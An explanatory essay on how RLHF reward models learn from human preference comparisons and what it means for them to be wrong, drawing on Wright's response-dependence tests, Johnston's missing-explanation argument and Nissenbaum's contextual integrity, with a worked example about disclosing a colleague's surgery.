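# What it means for a reward model to be wrong when human judgment sets the standard

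## How a reward model learns from human judgments

A reward model is a model that scores text produced by a language model. Developers train it on the judgments of people who have compared such texts, then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers use it for qualities, such as tact, that people recognise easily but struggle to define.

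A reward model stands in for human judgment, so it is clearly wrong about that judgment when it gives a high score to a text that people would reject. For many questions, human judgment is only a way to find the answer, and it can be wrong too. The annotators, who compare outputs to produce the training labels, may all believe a false date. But whether it is appropriate to tell a colleague about someone's illness seems to depend in some way on what people find appropriate. If human judgment is what makes an answer correct, it is much less clear what it would take for the reward model or the annotators to be wrong. The difficulty is partly philosophical and partly due to how companies collect and use labels.

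### Comparing two replies

In an invented example, someone asks an office assistant built on a language model why Dana is away. Reply A says only that Dana is on leave and names a substitute. Reply B mentions surgery, although Dana had asked for confidentiality. When 100 annotators compare the replies, 62 prefer A and 38 prefer B.

Annotators choose between replies instead of writing ideal ones because choosing is far easier. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition for why the data works so well. The interface often also lets annotators record how strongly they prefer one reply. Early work on Claude, Anthropic's language model, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the developers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training. An annotator who finds reply B outrageous therefore contributes the same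 label as one who finds reply A slightly better phrased. The label is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, so one reply can win even when both are wrong.

When several people judge the same pair, developers have to combine their choices into one label or score, a step called aggregation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two options for a simple comparison. If 62 percent of annotators prefer A, majority rule yields the single label "A is better" and discards the other 38 percent's choices. The alternative is to keep the percentage. Developers may also check the annotators by measuring how much they agree with one another or by testing them on gold labels, which are answers the designers fixed in advance.

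Often only one annotator judges each pair, so there is nothing to combine. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the convention. Dana's case then enters the data as a win for either A or B, with a 38% chance that it is B.

### From choices to a score

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r may be any number, positive or negative, gives the form that reward models use:

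P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is modelled as the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3.2 for reply A is meaningful only relative to reply B's score.

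The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number at the end of the text. Training adjusts its parameters to lower a loss, and for each comparison the loss is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). In Dana's case, with all hundred labels in the data, the total loss is −62 ln P − 38 ln(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model assigns to a preference for A. That sum is smallest at P = 0.62, which puts the score gap at ln(62/38), or about 0.49. (A real reward model shares its parameters across a great many cases and will not land exactly on the best value for each.)

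When the model is trained on the majority label alone, however, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. Only the influence of other examples and the shortness of training limit the gap. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook that developers typically make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Under the formula, the gaps between replies' scores add up, so if 62% of people prefer A to B, and 62% prefer B to a third reply C, about 73% must prefer A to C. But annotators' preferences can run in a circle, and they drift during labelling and shift with the framing of the question, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 8*, none of which can be represented by a single score per reply.

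### What the score does to the language model

Once developers have a reward model, they can score replies that no person has ever read. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point:

objective = average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

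The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets its weight.

At the exact optimum of this objective, training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply. A gap of 0.49 then multiplies the odds by about 134, and the trained model gives reply A more than 99% of the time. The reward model correctly predicts the 62–38 division among people, but the trained model's behaviour is nearly uniform because the objective does not require it to reproduce that division.

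Developers sometimes use a cruder method, in which they generate many replies, keep the highest-scoring one, and train on that. Only the order of the scores matters, so the top reply is kept whether it leads by 0.01 or 10. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Coyne argues that almost all the questions about the role of annotators also apply to these methods.

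### Testing on comparisons the model has not seen

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. Accuracy is the share of these in which the reply the human judge chose gets the higher score, and random guessing gives 50%.

Suppose the test set contains all hundred judgments of Dana's case. A reward model that scores A above B gets 62 of them right. No reward model can do better, because it must give each reply the same score regardless of which annotator made the judgment. If the test set contains only the majority label, the same model is 100% accurate. With either test set, a score gap of 0.49 gives the same accuracy as a gap of 5, because accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher.

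Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts the fraction of users who would prefer one output to the other, which in Dana's case would be something like 0.62. They used 150 pairs from six datasets and a reward model that was, at the time, the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its predictions correlated with the estimated user preferences at 0.80 where the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 where it had several. The reward model is old and the sample is small. The researchers also didn't poll a population. Three annotators guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each reply, and the researchers averaged the guesses, a method they considered more reliable than taking three direct votes. Even so, the correlation was lower where one would expect it to be, on prompts where people can reasonably differ.

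A high score on a reward-model benchmark, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", is also only indirect evidence of what developers want. They train the reward model to predict preferences, but they care about the language model it is used to train.

### Human labels, AI judges and rubrics in 2026

People no longer supply most of the feedback. A developer can prompt a language model to compare two replies and use its choice as training data in place of a person's. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that this became the default after some early debate about whether it worked, and estimates that a comparison costs under one cent from a model and one to ten dollars or more from a person. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known early version. The developers write a list of principles. A feedback model then receives a prompt, two replies and some of the principles,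 and selects the reply that fits those principles better.

Companies still use human annotators, though. Anthropic reports in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, while its post-training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. OpenAI also uses human "AI trainers" to rate quality, according to a 404 Media report described in Schwartz (2026), *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*; according to the headline, they cheated with AI. If that is right, AI produced some of the labels that are counted as human. The leading companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and have not disclosed the balance between human and AI labels in their latest models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a given model's sense of discretion comes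 from people.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Bias is measured against a target, so the rule makes sense only if human judgment, once the noise averages out, is close to that target, which is still in dispute for a case like Dana's.

The third source is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, uses to score a reply. For a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, one criterion might be that the reply names exactly five, and a less exact one might be that the language stimulates curiosity. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still describe RLHF as the dominant approach to alignment, but they say its single score is hard to interpret and present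 rubrics as the remedy. A rubric does show what a score is based on. In Dana's case, it could include the line "does not reveal medical details". But someone would still have to decide whether that line belongs in the rubric, and whether it applies when Dana has already told half the office.

AI judges can also go wrong in a consistent direction. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers and had a model write replacements. AI judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and when the researchers gave a judge a standard rubric, it scored the model's version higher every time. Calling this a failure of the judges assumes that the experts wrote the better sections, and that assumption also rests on human judgment.

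### Is 0.49 the right answer?

Only seventy of the hundred annotators had seen Dana's request for confidentiality. Most of the other thirty preferred the reply that mentions surgery, perhaps because it is more informative.

| Annotators | Prefer A | Prefer B | Fitted score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | 0.49 |
| The 70 who had seen the request | 54 | 16 | 1.22 |
| The 30 who had not | 8 | 22 | −1.01 |

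A reward model that outputs a gap of 0.49 fits the full hundred labels as well as any gap can. Its average loss is 0.664, compared with 0.722 for a model that outputs 1.22. On the labels from the seventy informed annotators, the order reverses, with losses of 0.590 for the first model and 0.538 for the second. Held-out data cannot settle which model is right, because the developer must first decide whose judgments to include.

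If annotators are like thermometers, there is a fact about whether reply B was appropriate, just as a room has a temperature whatever a thermometer shows. On this view, thirty annotators lacked what they needed to detect that fact, in the way that a hundred thermometers above the same radiator will all misread the room's temperature. The reward model has accurately learned a figure that includes the annotators' mistake.

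A vote differs from a thermometer reading because it constitutes the result, in philosophers' terms, rather than tracking it. If 62 of 100 members vote for a motion, the motion passes, and there is no further result that the members could have missed. Coyne describes this kind of role for annotators, in which a representative group could have the authority to settle a dispute without claiming to have found the "correct" answer. Coyne's claim is about what developers then have reason to do, and saying that such a group could make a disclosure appropriate goes further. But if it could, 0.49 could not be wrong, except perhaps because the wrong people voted. An assembly might similarly rule that members who never received the motion were not entitled to vote on it, in which case the result was 54 to 16.

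## What it is for judgments to make something true

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love every pious act and no others. They disagree about which fact explains the other. Socrates holds that the gods love an act because it is pious, and that its piety depends on something else, such as the nature of the act. Euthyphro holds that an act is pious because the gods love it. Listing the pious acts could not settle the dispute, since both men would give the same list.

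People's judgments may track the facts, as a thermometer tracks temperature, or constitute them, as votes constitute the result of an election. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, it can arise wherever people's judgments and the facts agree. The agreement alone is equally good evidence for both possibilities, so Wright looked for another way to tell them apart.

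"Because" here expresses what many philosophers now call grounding, which Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, describes as a relation in which one fact makes another obtain without causing it. The gods' love does not produce piety in the way that heat melts ice. Smith, following Gideon Rosen, also distinguishes the features that make a thing F from the reason why those features make it F. Without that distinction, it is easy to dismiss Euthyphro too quickly. Most people would say that reply B was inappropriate in Dana's case because it revealed the surgery after Dana had asked for confidentiality. That answer mentions nobody's judgment, but it only names the feature that makes the reply inappropriate. Someone could accept it and still hold that breaking a confidence makes a reply inappropriate because of the way suitable people judge such breaches.

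### Johnston's definition and Wright's basic equation

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, quotes the definition of response-dependent concepts as those that exhibit "a conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses" in specified conditions. The standard example is red. On this view, nobody could fully explain what it is for a thing to be red without mentioning how it looks to people. Humour and fashion are less contested examples, because hardly anyone thinks a joke could be funny independently of what makes people laugh.

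Wright concentrates on one kind of response, which is judgment. Nausea and amusement are responses too, but Wright considers them too crude for subjects such as morality or people's intentions. The agreement between fact and judgment then takes the form of what Wright calls a basic equation:

x is F if and only if, under certain conditions, S judges that x is F

Here x is any object or event, F is a quality and S is whoever is judging. If x is an act, F is piety and S is a god whose response is love, the equation states what Socrates and Euthyphro agreed on, so its truth cannot show which of them is right. Yates makes the same point about shape. It may well be true that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to normal people in normal conditions, yet the natural view is that it looks square to them because it is square.

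The conditions in the equation usually concern how a person would respond, so a tomato that nobody has ever seen can be red. A motion, by contrast, passes only if members actually vote for it. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, argues that many social concepts depend on actual responses in this way. For instance, in a game where the referee's call settles the score, there is no goal until the referee calls one. Hindriks calls this acceptance-dependence and treats it as a separate kind of response-dependence.

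### The chameleon

The basic equation fails when the conditions for judging a thing well also change the thing. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but when someone switches on the light, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet.

While the room is dark, the chameleon is red, so the left side of the equation for red is true. The right side concerns what an observer would judge in good conditions. It is false, because in good light the observer would judge that the chameleon is green, so the equation fails. The equation for green also fails, because the chameleon is not green in the dark, although an observer in good light would judge that it is. Johnston calls this the problem of "altering". Altering has nothing to do with whether colour depends on judgment, so a test for such dependence should not be sensitive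 to it.

Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front:

If the conditions obtain, then (x is F if and only if S judges that x is F)

This provisional equation compares the chameleon's colour with a judgment made in the same circumstances. In the light, the chameleon is green and the observer judges that it is green, as the equation requires. In the dark, the conditions are not met, so the equation implies nothing about the chameleon's colour.

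The drawback is that the provisional equation covers only what someone is in a good position to judge, whereas the basic equation was supposed to cover everything. Anyone who thinks that judgment also settles the colour of a chameleon in the dark needs a further argument. The same problem arises with secrets, because a person may have to learn a piece of information to judge whether it is still a secret, which adds to the number of people who know it.

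### Wright's four tests

A provisional equation can be true whether judgments track the facts or constitute them. Wright therefore proposes four tests, and argues that if the equation for a concept passes all of them, the judgments of well-placed people determine what the concept applies to.

For colour, the conditions are ordinary. The surface is in full view, fairly close and roughly still, in daylight like that found out of the shade around noon on an overcast summer day. The observer has normal eyesight, pays attention, knows which object is in question and has the concept of the colour. Wright adds that the observer must have no doubt that these conditions hold.

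The first test is whether people can know the equation a priori, that is, by reflecting on the concept without investigating the world. People have to look at a particular apple to find out whether it is red. But Wright thinks anyone who understands the word "red" can know without investigation that, in good conditions, people with normal eyesight judge a thing to be red just when it is. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) give a reason for the test. If only experience could show that the equation was true, we could conceive of it being false. We could then conceive of a red thing that well-placed observers all judged not to be red, which would mean thinking of its colour as independent of their judgment.

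On its own, this test is too easy to pass. Yates gives an example in which the conditions are "conducive to correctly judging shape by sight" and the observers can accurately identify shapes by sight. It is a priori that such people, in such conditions, will find square things square, but only because the description guarantees it. Wright's second test therefore requires the conditions to be substantive, meaning that they must not amount to "whatever it takes" to judge correctly. This is also why Wright relies on statistically normal conditions and not on ideal ones. The two tests work best together. To apply them, one starts with a trivial equation, replaces the "whatever it takes" clauses with real descriptions of eyes and lighting, and checks whether the result is still a priori. In Wright's view, the equation for red remains a priori after the replacement, but the equation for square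 does not.

Wright's third test, the independence condition, requires that the conditions for judging whether something is F be stated without assuming which things are F. If the conditions for judging colour included "the object's colour stays the same while the observer looks", they would presuppose that the object had some colour before anyone judged it. Wright's list includes no such condition.

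It does require the observer to have the concept of red, and the word "red" appears on both sides of the equation. Wright replies that he is not trying to define red in other terms, so using the concept is harmless as long as nobody assumes in advance which things it applies to. Johnston objects that this assumption is hard to avoid. A belief that an apple is red can determine what counts as red only if the belief has content, and it seems to have content only if the concept of red already applies to some things and not to others.

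Yates partly defends the analysis. The word "good" in "judges that x is good" helps to identify a psychological state, so the analysis is circular in its concepts but not in what it says about the things themselves. But Yates thinks the circularity makes it hard to see how anyone could know such an equation a priori, and suspects that nobody can. If that is right, Wright's own formulation may fail the first test, even for colour.

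The difficulty is much worse for facts about belief. The lecture notes report Paul Boghossian's objection that judgments cannot constitute all the facts about what people judge, because a judgment must have content before it can constitute anything.

The fourth test is whether the equation could pass the first three for some reason other than that judgment makes the fact. Wright illustrates it with pain. If a person has the concept of pain, then that person is in pain if and only if they judge that they are. This seems to be a priori. The condition is substantive, since it requires only that the person have the concept, and it presupposes nothing about whether the person is in pain. Yet it would be odd to conclude that people put themselves in pain by judging that they hurt. A better explanation is that people are directly aware of their own pains and cannot mistake them, so their judgments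 track the pain perfectly.

This is why even complete reliability is not enough to show that judgment constitutes a fact. Wright holds that colour also passes the fourth test, and so passes all four. But the fourth test is the hardest to be sure about, because it requires that there be no rival explanation, and one might turn up later.

### Why shape fails

Shape fails the independence condition, even though people judge it by eye, as they do colour. A single glance in good light is usually enough to judge colour, but a square surface can look like a rhombus from one side, so a good judgment of shape requires views from several positions. If one observer walks around the object, the conditions for a good judgment must rule out a change of shape in the meantime. They must therefore include something like "the object keeps its shape", which presupposes that the object has a shape before the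 observer has finished judging.

To avoid this problem, Wright suggests that several people could look at the object simultaneously from different angles, and the majority verdict could count as the best judgment. Nobody would then need to assume that the shape was stable.

The second difficulty is more serious. People can check a shape without relying on how it looks, for instance by measuring it. To say that a surface is approximately square is to say, roughly, that correct measurements would find four nearly equal sides and four nearly right angles. When a ruler and an eye disagree, the ruler wins, or as Wright puts it, "operational criteria dominate the visual". With the measurements written in, the provisional equation becomes:

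If the conditions obtain, then (S judges that x is approximately square if and only if correct measurements of x would find nearly equal sides and nearly right angles)

This may well be true, but nobody could know it just by understanding the word "square". People learned from experience that careful observers agree with rulers, and the two could have disagreed. The equation fails the first test, so judgments of shape track a fact that does not depend on them.

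The same reasoning applies to any concept for which people accept a check that can overrule their considered judgment. Colour has no everyday equivalent of the ruler. An instrument can measure the light a surface reflects, but its makers had to rely on how things look to decide which reflectances count as red.

### How a judgment can still be wrong

Under the provisional equation, only judgments made in the right conditions determine whether a thing is red, so a person can judge that something is red and be wrong. A colour-blind person can be wrong about an apple, and so can a person with perfect eyesight who sees it under a yellow street lamp or isn't paying attention. All of them can be very confident, and they can even be in the majority, for example if everyone has to look at the apple under the street lamp.

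How funny a thing seems can also differ from how funny it is. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, suggests that a thing is funny if it is disposed to amuse us when we are suitably attentive. *The Simpsons* can therefore be funny even when it fails to amuse a tired viewer, while other things seem funny for a moment but are not.

The equation excludes mistakes made in the right conditions. Hindriks describes normal subjects in normal conditions as infallible about concepts of this kind. To show that someone's judgment of colour is wrong, a critic therefore has to find a condition that the person failed to meet. The second test rules out "she failed to see the colour correctly" as an answer, because the fault, such as the lamp, has to be identifiable without knowing the object's colour.

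In Dana's case, a natural requirement is that a judge has seen the request for confidentiality. The choices of the thirty annotators who had not seen it would then have no more authority than colour judgments made in the dark. The other seventy favoured reply A by 54 to 16. Wright's equation is supposed to hold for every suitable judge, so if all seventy were suitable, and each was judging which reply was more appropriate, it would imply both that A was more appropriate and that it was not. Then either some of the seventy failed a condition that nobody has yet stated, or an equation of this form is not true of appropriateness. The equation alone cannot show which, and it contains no rule for counting votes.

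### Two theories of what the responses do

Philosophers who accept an equation of this kind disagree about why it is true. Philip Pettit distinguishes two theories in his encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit, 2005).

The first theory, which Johnston explored, is about the property itself. To be red is to be disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions, just as to be fragile is to be disposed to break under ordinary pressure. The surface feature that gives an object this disposition may differ between a tomato and a fire engine. Redness is the further property of having some feature that makes a thing look red, rather than any of those features itself. The equation is a priori because it expresses what redness is.

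Pettit prefers the second theory, on which people's responses only determine which property the word "red" names. The property may be entirely physical, such as a pattern in how a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. That pattern would exist even if nobody had ever looked at it. But "red" names that pattern rather than another because that pattern makes things look red to the people who use the word.

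Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, explains how this could happen without anyone having thought about normal observers or dispositions. A child who learns the word "red" learns that people find out whether things are red by looking, and that looking usually works but sometimes fails, since people disagree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts. Speakers assume they are all trying to pick out the same real property, so they look for something that explains the disagreement. Over time they have traced disagreements to coloured glasses, strange lighting and colour blindness, and they discount judgments made under those influences. The remaining conditions are what philosophers call normal conditions.

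Speakers need a reason for discounting some influences and not others, or they could dismiss any judgment they disliked. Pettit argues that they are right to discount an influence if doing so best helps them to pick out the same objective property. Favourable conditions therefore result from how people correct one another, and nobody can stipulate them at will. Even so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Jackson and Pettit accept that observers in favourable conditions might fail to converge on any single property, in which case the word may not refer to anything.

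This second theory gives a split answer to the Euthyphro question. Euthyphro is right about the word "red", which names a certain property because of how that property looks to people, but Socrates is right that the apple looks red because it has the property. On both theories, people can know a priori that red things look red in favourable conditions, so the two will often give the same answer about who has made a mistake. They can give different answers about what would happen if human eyesight changed, especially if "red" would still name the property it names now.

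Pettit's theory also challenges Wright's claim that colour passes the fourth test. If "red" names a way of reflecting light, the equation is a priori because of how the word got its meaning, and observers are still tracking something that surfaces have anyway. The test is meant to exclude this kind of rival explanation. Yates similarly concludes that, on Pettit's account, the equation's being a priori does not support the view that redness itself depends on responses. The step from "everyone who understands the word knows this" to "judgment makes it so" is therefore less direct than Wright's tests suggest.

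### The missing-explanation argument

Johnston came to doubt that ordinary colour concepts fit the first theory, although Johnston had explored it. People ordinarily think that a tomato looks red because it is red. If being red simply is being disposed to look red, that explanation seems to go missing. In the version that Yates sets out, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
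2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red, and this is a true empirical explanation.
3. If two statements are equivalent as an a priori and necessary matter, swapping one for the other in a true empirical explanation does not produce an explanation that is false a priori.
4. Swapping the statements in premise 1 turns the explanation in premise 2 into this: some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
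5. That explanation is false a priori, because nothing explains itself in this way.

At least one of the first three premises must therefore be false. Johnston keeps the second because colour is something people sense, and sensing a quality seems to require that the quality explain how things look. Johnston also keeps the third, which is a principle about explanation in general. Johnston therefore rejects the first, and with it the claim that the ordinary concept of red is the concept of a disposition to look red.

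This conclusion concerns only the concept of red. The property of being red could still be a disposition, just as water turned out to be H2O although nobody could have learned this by thinking about the concept of water. One could also decide to revise the ordinary concept. And the argument has no force against a concept for which the second premise is implausible, such as the lecture notes' example of the nauseating. "It nauseates people because it is nauseating" explains little, so it is no objection to a theory that it makes this explanation empty.

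Peter Menzies and Pettit accept the principle in the third premise but deny that Johnston has applied it correctly. They argue that a question such as "Why is this tomato disposed to look red?" is ambiguous. It can be about why the tomato has the disposition, which something about its skin would explain, or about why the tomato looks red when people look at it in daylight. The equivalence in the first premise concerns having the disposition, but the ordinary thought that things look red because they are red concerns the disposition's showing itself. Applying the equivalence to that thought gives "it looks red in normal conditions because it is disposed to look red in normal conditions", which is no emptier than "the glass broke because it was fragile".

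Johnston responds that people's ability to sense colour requires the stronger explanation, in which redness explains the disposition itself. Yates raises a different doubt about Menzies and Pettit's reply. The explanation they defend has to be causal, and it is not obvious that a disposition causes the behaviour that reveals it. If a thing with the disposition must look red whenever the circumstances are right, having the disposition and looking red may be too closely connected to be cause and effect. The cause would then be the chemistry of the skin, and the disposition would be a sort of summary of what that chemistry does.

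Alexander Miller instead attacks the third premise. Miller argues that swapping one expression for another in an explanation is legitimate only if the two have the same content, and that equations of this kind are not meant to state that they do. Yates is unpersuaded, arguing that the equation could be a priori only if the two expressions had the same content.

Johnston restated the argument in 1998. One objection to the restated version is that the allegedly missing explanation was never empirical, and only looks empirical because of how Johnston sets the scene. If so, a response-dependent account would be compatible with anything we could discover by investigating tomatoes and eyes, and the principle about swapping statements would not apply, because it covers only empirical explanations.

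Another reply concedes more to Johnston. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, agrees that the argument defeats response-dependence as philosophers have usually formulated it, but attributes the problem to the formulation. The remedy resembles the move from behaviourism to functionalism in the philosophy of mind. A behaviourist identifies pain with a tendency to wince and cry out, which makes it hard to see how pain could explain that tendency. A functionalist identifies pain by its causes and effects, as something that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing. Redness would likewise be a property defined partly by its effect on how things look, instead of a bare tendency to look a certain way.

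This may seem to make the explanation empty again, since the tomato now looks red because it has a property that makes things look red. In *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, Bradley (2012) considers the same worry about functionalism in general. If a property is defined by its causes and effects, its connection to them may seem too close, because it is necessary, because it holds by definition, or because it makes explanations vacuous. Bradley argues that none of these is a serious problem. The explanation of why the tomato looks red is thin, but it does rule out alternatives, such as a green tomato under a red lamp.

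Pettit's second theory has the simplest answer because it identifies redness with a way of reflecting light rather than with the disposition. A way of reflecting light can cause a tomato to look red, so the explanation isn't circular. But on this theory, at least for colour, the judgments no longer make the tomato red.

These replies may all be unnecessary for values. López de Sa points out that psychology could explain why people are disposed to find certain things amusing. Perhaps a joke leads them to expect a connection between ideas that they know are unconnected. Nobody would add the joke's being funny as a further cause. If the same is true of values generally, the explanation that Johnston found missing should be missing. López de Sa admits that this would not persuade someone who thinks that goodness does explain people's responses, or who denies that a value must explain anything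 to be real.

Most of the seventy informed annotators presumably rejected reply B because it revealed the surgery after Dana had asked for confidentiality. If the reply's inappropriateness was a further cause of their choice, then "inappropriate" is like "red", and Johnston's argument is a problem for any attempt to define "inappropriate" by people's dispositions to object. If the request and the surgery fully explain their choice, then "inappropriate" is like "funny", and the argument is no reason to think the annotators were responding to anything more.

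## Whether judgments settle which disclosures are appropriate

Dana's doctor, the payroll office and a curious colleague might all learn about the surgery, but most people would object only to the colleague knowing. The information is equally sensitive in each case, so sensitivity alone cannot explain which disclosures are appropriate. Many researchers who study privacy in language models start from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, sharing personal information respects privacy as long as it follows the norms of the social context, such as healthcare, education or work.

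These norms may be unwritten, vague or purely local. People do not ask coworkers about their salaries, and they are angry when a friend reveals details of their troubled marriage. But clients expect lawyers to share their educational credentials, and tax authorities require people to report their earnings. Nissenbaum thinks the last two disclosures do not sacrifice privacy, because the information goes where it should.

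### The five parameters of a disclosure

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum argues that a complete privacy norm specifies five things. Changing any one of them can reverse the verdict, as Dana's case shows.

| Parameter | In reply B | A change that might make the disclosure appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The office assistant | Dana |
| Recipient | A curious colleague | The company's doctor |
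| Subject | Dana | The colleague who asked |
| Type of information | Surgery | Date of return |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | With Dana's permission |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. Confidentiality and consent are familiar examples, but information can also pass because the law requires it or someone pays for it. Nissenbaum uses the principle to explain what is wrong with a common defence of cameras in public places, that any passer-by could have seen the same people. People can see a passer-by who looks at them but not whoever is watching through a camera, so the camera removes a condition of reciprocity.

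If a description leaves out one of the five parameters, people may fill the gap in different ways. This may have happened with the thirty annotators who never saw Dana's request. They judged a disclosure with no stated transmission principle, and most of them seem to have assumed that sharing was allowed. They were judging a different disclosure from the other seventy, which is a reason to set their answers aside whichever reply one thinks was better.

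### Criticising an established norm

Nissenbaum requires norms to be legitimate as well as customary, because otherwise an office could make any disclosure appropriate by getting used to it. When a practice breaches an established norm, such as when a priest reveals a confession, Nissenbaum presumes it is a violation and then compares the practice with the norm. The comparison covers whose interests each serves, how each affects ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and how well each promotes the purposes of the context.

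The purposes of the context matter because a comparison of interests is often inconclusive. Employers want to know which applicants are healthy, and applicants would rather they did not. But if patients fear that their medical information will reach employers, they may lie to their doctors or avoid them, endangering their own health and other people's. Medical confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of healthcare as well as the interests of patients. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes. Doctors may have to report an infectious disease to public health officials even if the patient objects, because reporting helps contain it.

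Established norms have an advantage in this comparison. Nissenbaum presumes they reflect a settled compromise between competing interests, which is why she speaks of "appropriateness" rather than correctness or excellence. She expects critics to call this naive, since a practice may have become established because it suits powerful people. She hopes her method will expose such cases.

The theory therefore contains two standards for whether a disclosure is appropriate. One is whether it fits the norms people have, and the other is whether it fits norms worth having. Human judgment might settle only one of these questions.

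AI researchers have mostly applied only the first standard, and have often used a substitute for it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that use contextual integrity to evaluate language models. They concluded that all nine used substitutes for privacy norms, such as laws or people's stated preferences, and that none assessed whether the norms were legitimate. In October 2026, *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* found that attempts to apply the theory still tended to encode fixed norms from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the researchers' own judgment.

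### What a community accepts

Perhaps a disclosure is appropriate simply because the community accepts it. Hindriks offers two formulas for how a status can depend on acceptance. In the first, a thing has a status in a context if and only if the relevant group accepts that it does, as people once accepted shells as money. In the second, the group accepts a rule, and the rule determines whether the thing has the status. Disclosure fits the second formula better. If people in Dana's office accept a rule that requests for confidentiality should be honoured, the rule covers requests about surgery even if nobody there has thought about surgery in particular.

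On this view, an individual can easily be mistaken by misjudging what the others accept, but according to Hindriks, the whole community cannot be mistaken as long as its members are right about one another's beliefs.

An outsider could then know a community's norms better than its members do. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation had about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more closely than any single participant's ratings matched them. It still made some large errors, such as predicting 2.73 for reading in church when the participants' average was 6.43. If acceptance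 makes the norm, and the participants are typical of their community, that average is enough to show that the model was wrong about reading in church.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is mainly an estimate of a shared norm, and only to a lesser extent a personal preference. But the participants were not asked to guess the average. Someone who knows that others frown on reading in church, but disagrees with them, would count as inaccurate for answering honestly.

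The best argument for the acceptance view is that it explains when people may hold one another to account. Van Schoelandt (2018) argues in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demand in question, and that shared social norms make this possible. Suppose a new colleague comes from a place where people discuss operations freely, and mentions Dana's surgery without knowing about the request. Dana might be upset, but resentment would hardly be fitting. Shared social norms can also have real authority. The philosopher Testini gives the example of a visitor who wears shoes into a Hindu temple and might appropriately feel guilty, although the norm exists only because people recognise it.

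A recent objection to acceptance theories is that a rule can be a social norm even if few people accept it. In an office where everyone privately thinks it silly to hide an illness, people might still lower their voices, change the subject when a colleague comes in, and apologise if they let something slip. Few of them accept the rule that illness should be hidden, so on an acceptance theory it is not a norm there. Lawless (2025), in *Against acceptance theories of social norms*, argues that such theories draw an arbitrary line. We appeal to social norms to explain what people do or what they should do, and the rules people accept are not a special category for either purpose. Lawless proposes that a rule is a social norm as long as people cooperate with practices that represent it as valid, whether or not they accept it. Spiekermann and Dietrich (2025), in *What Are Social Norms?*, similarly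 trace norms to a process of communication, often without words, and compare it to creating a contract by signing.

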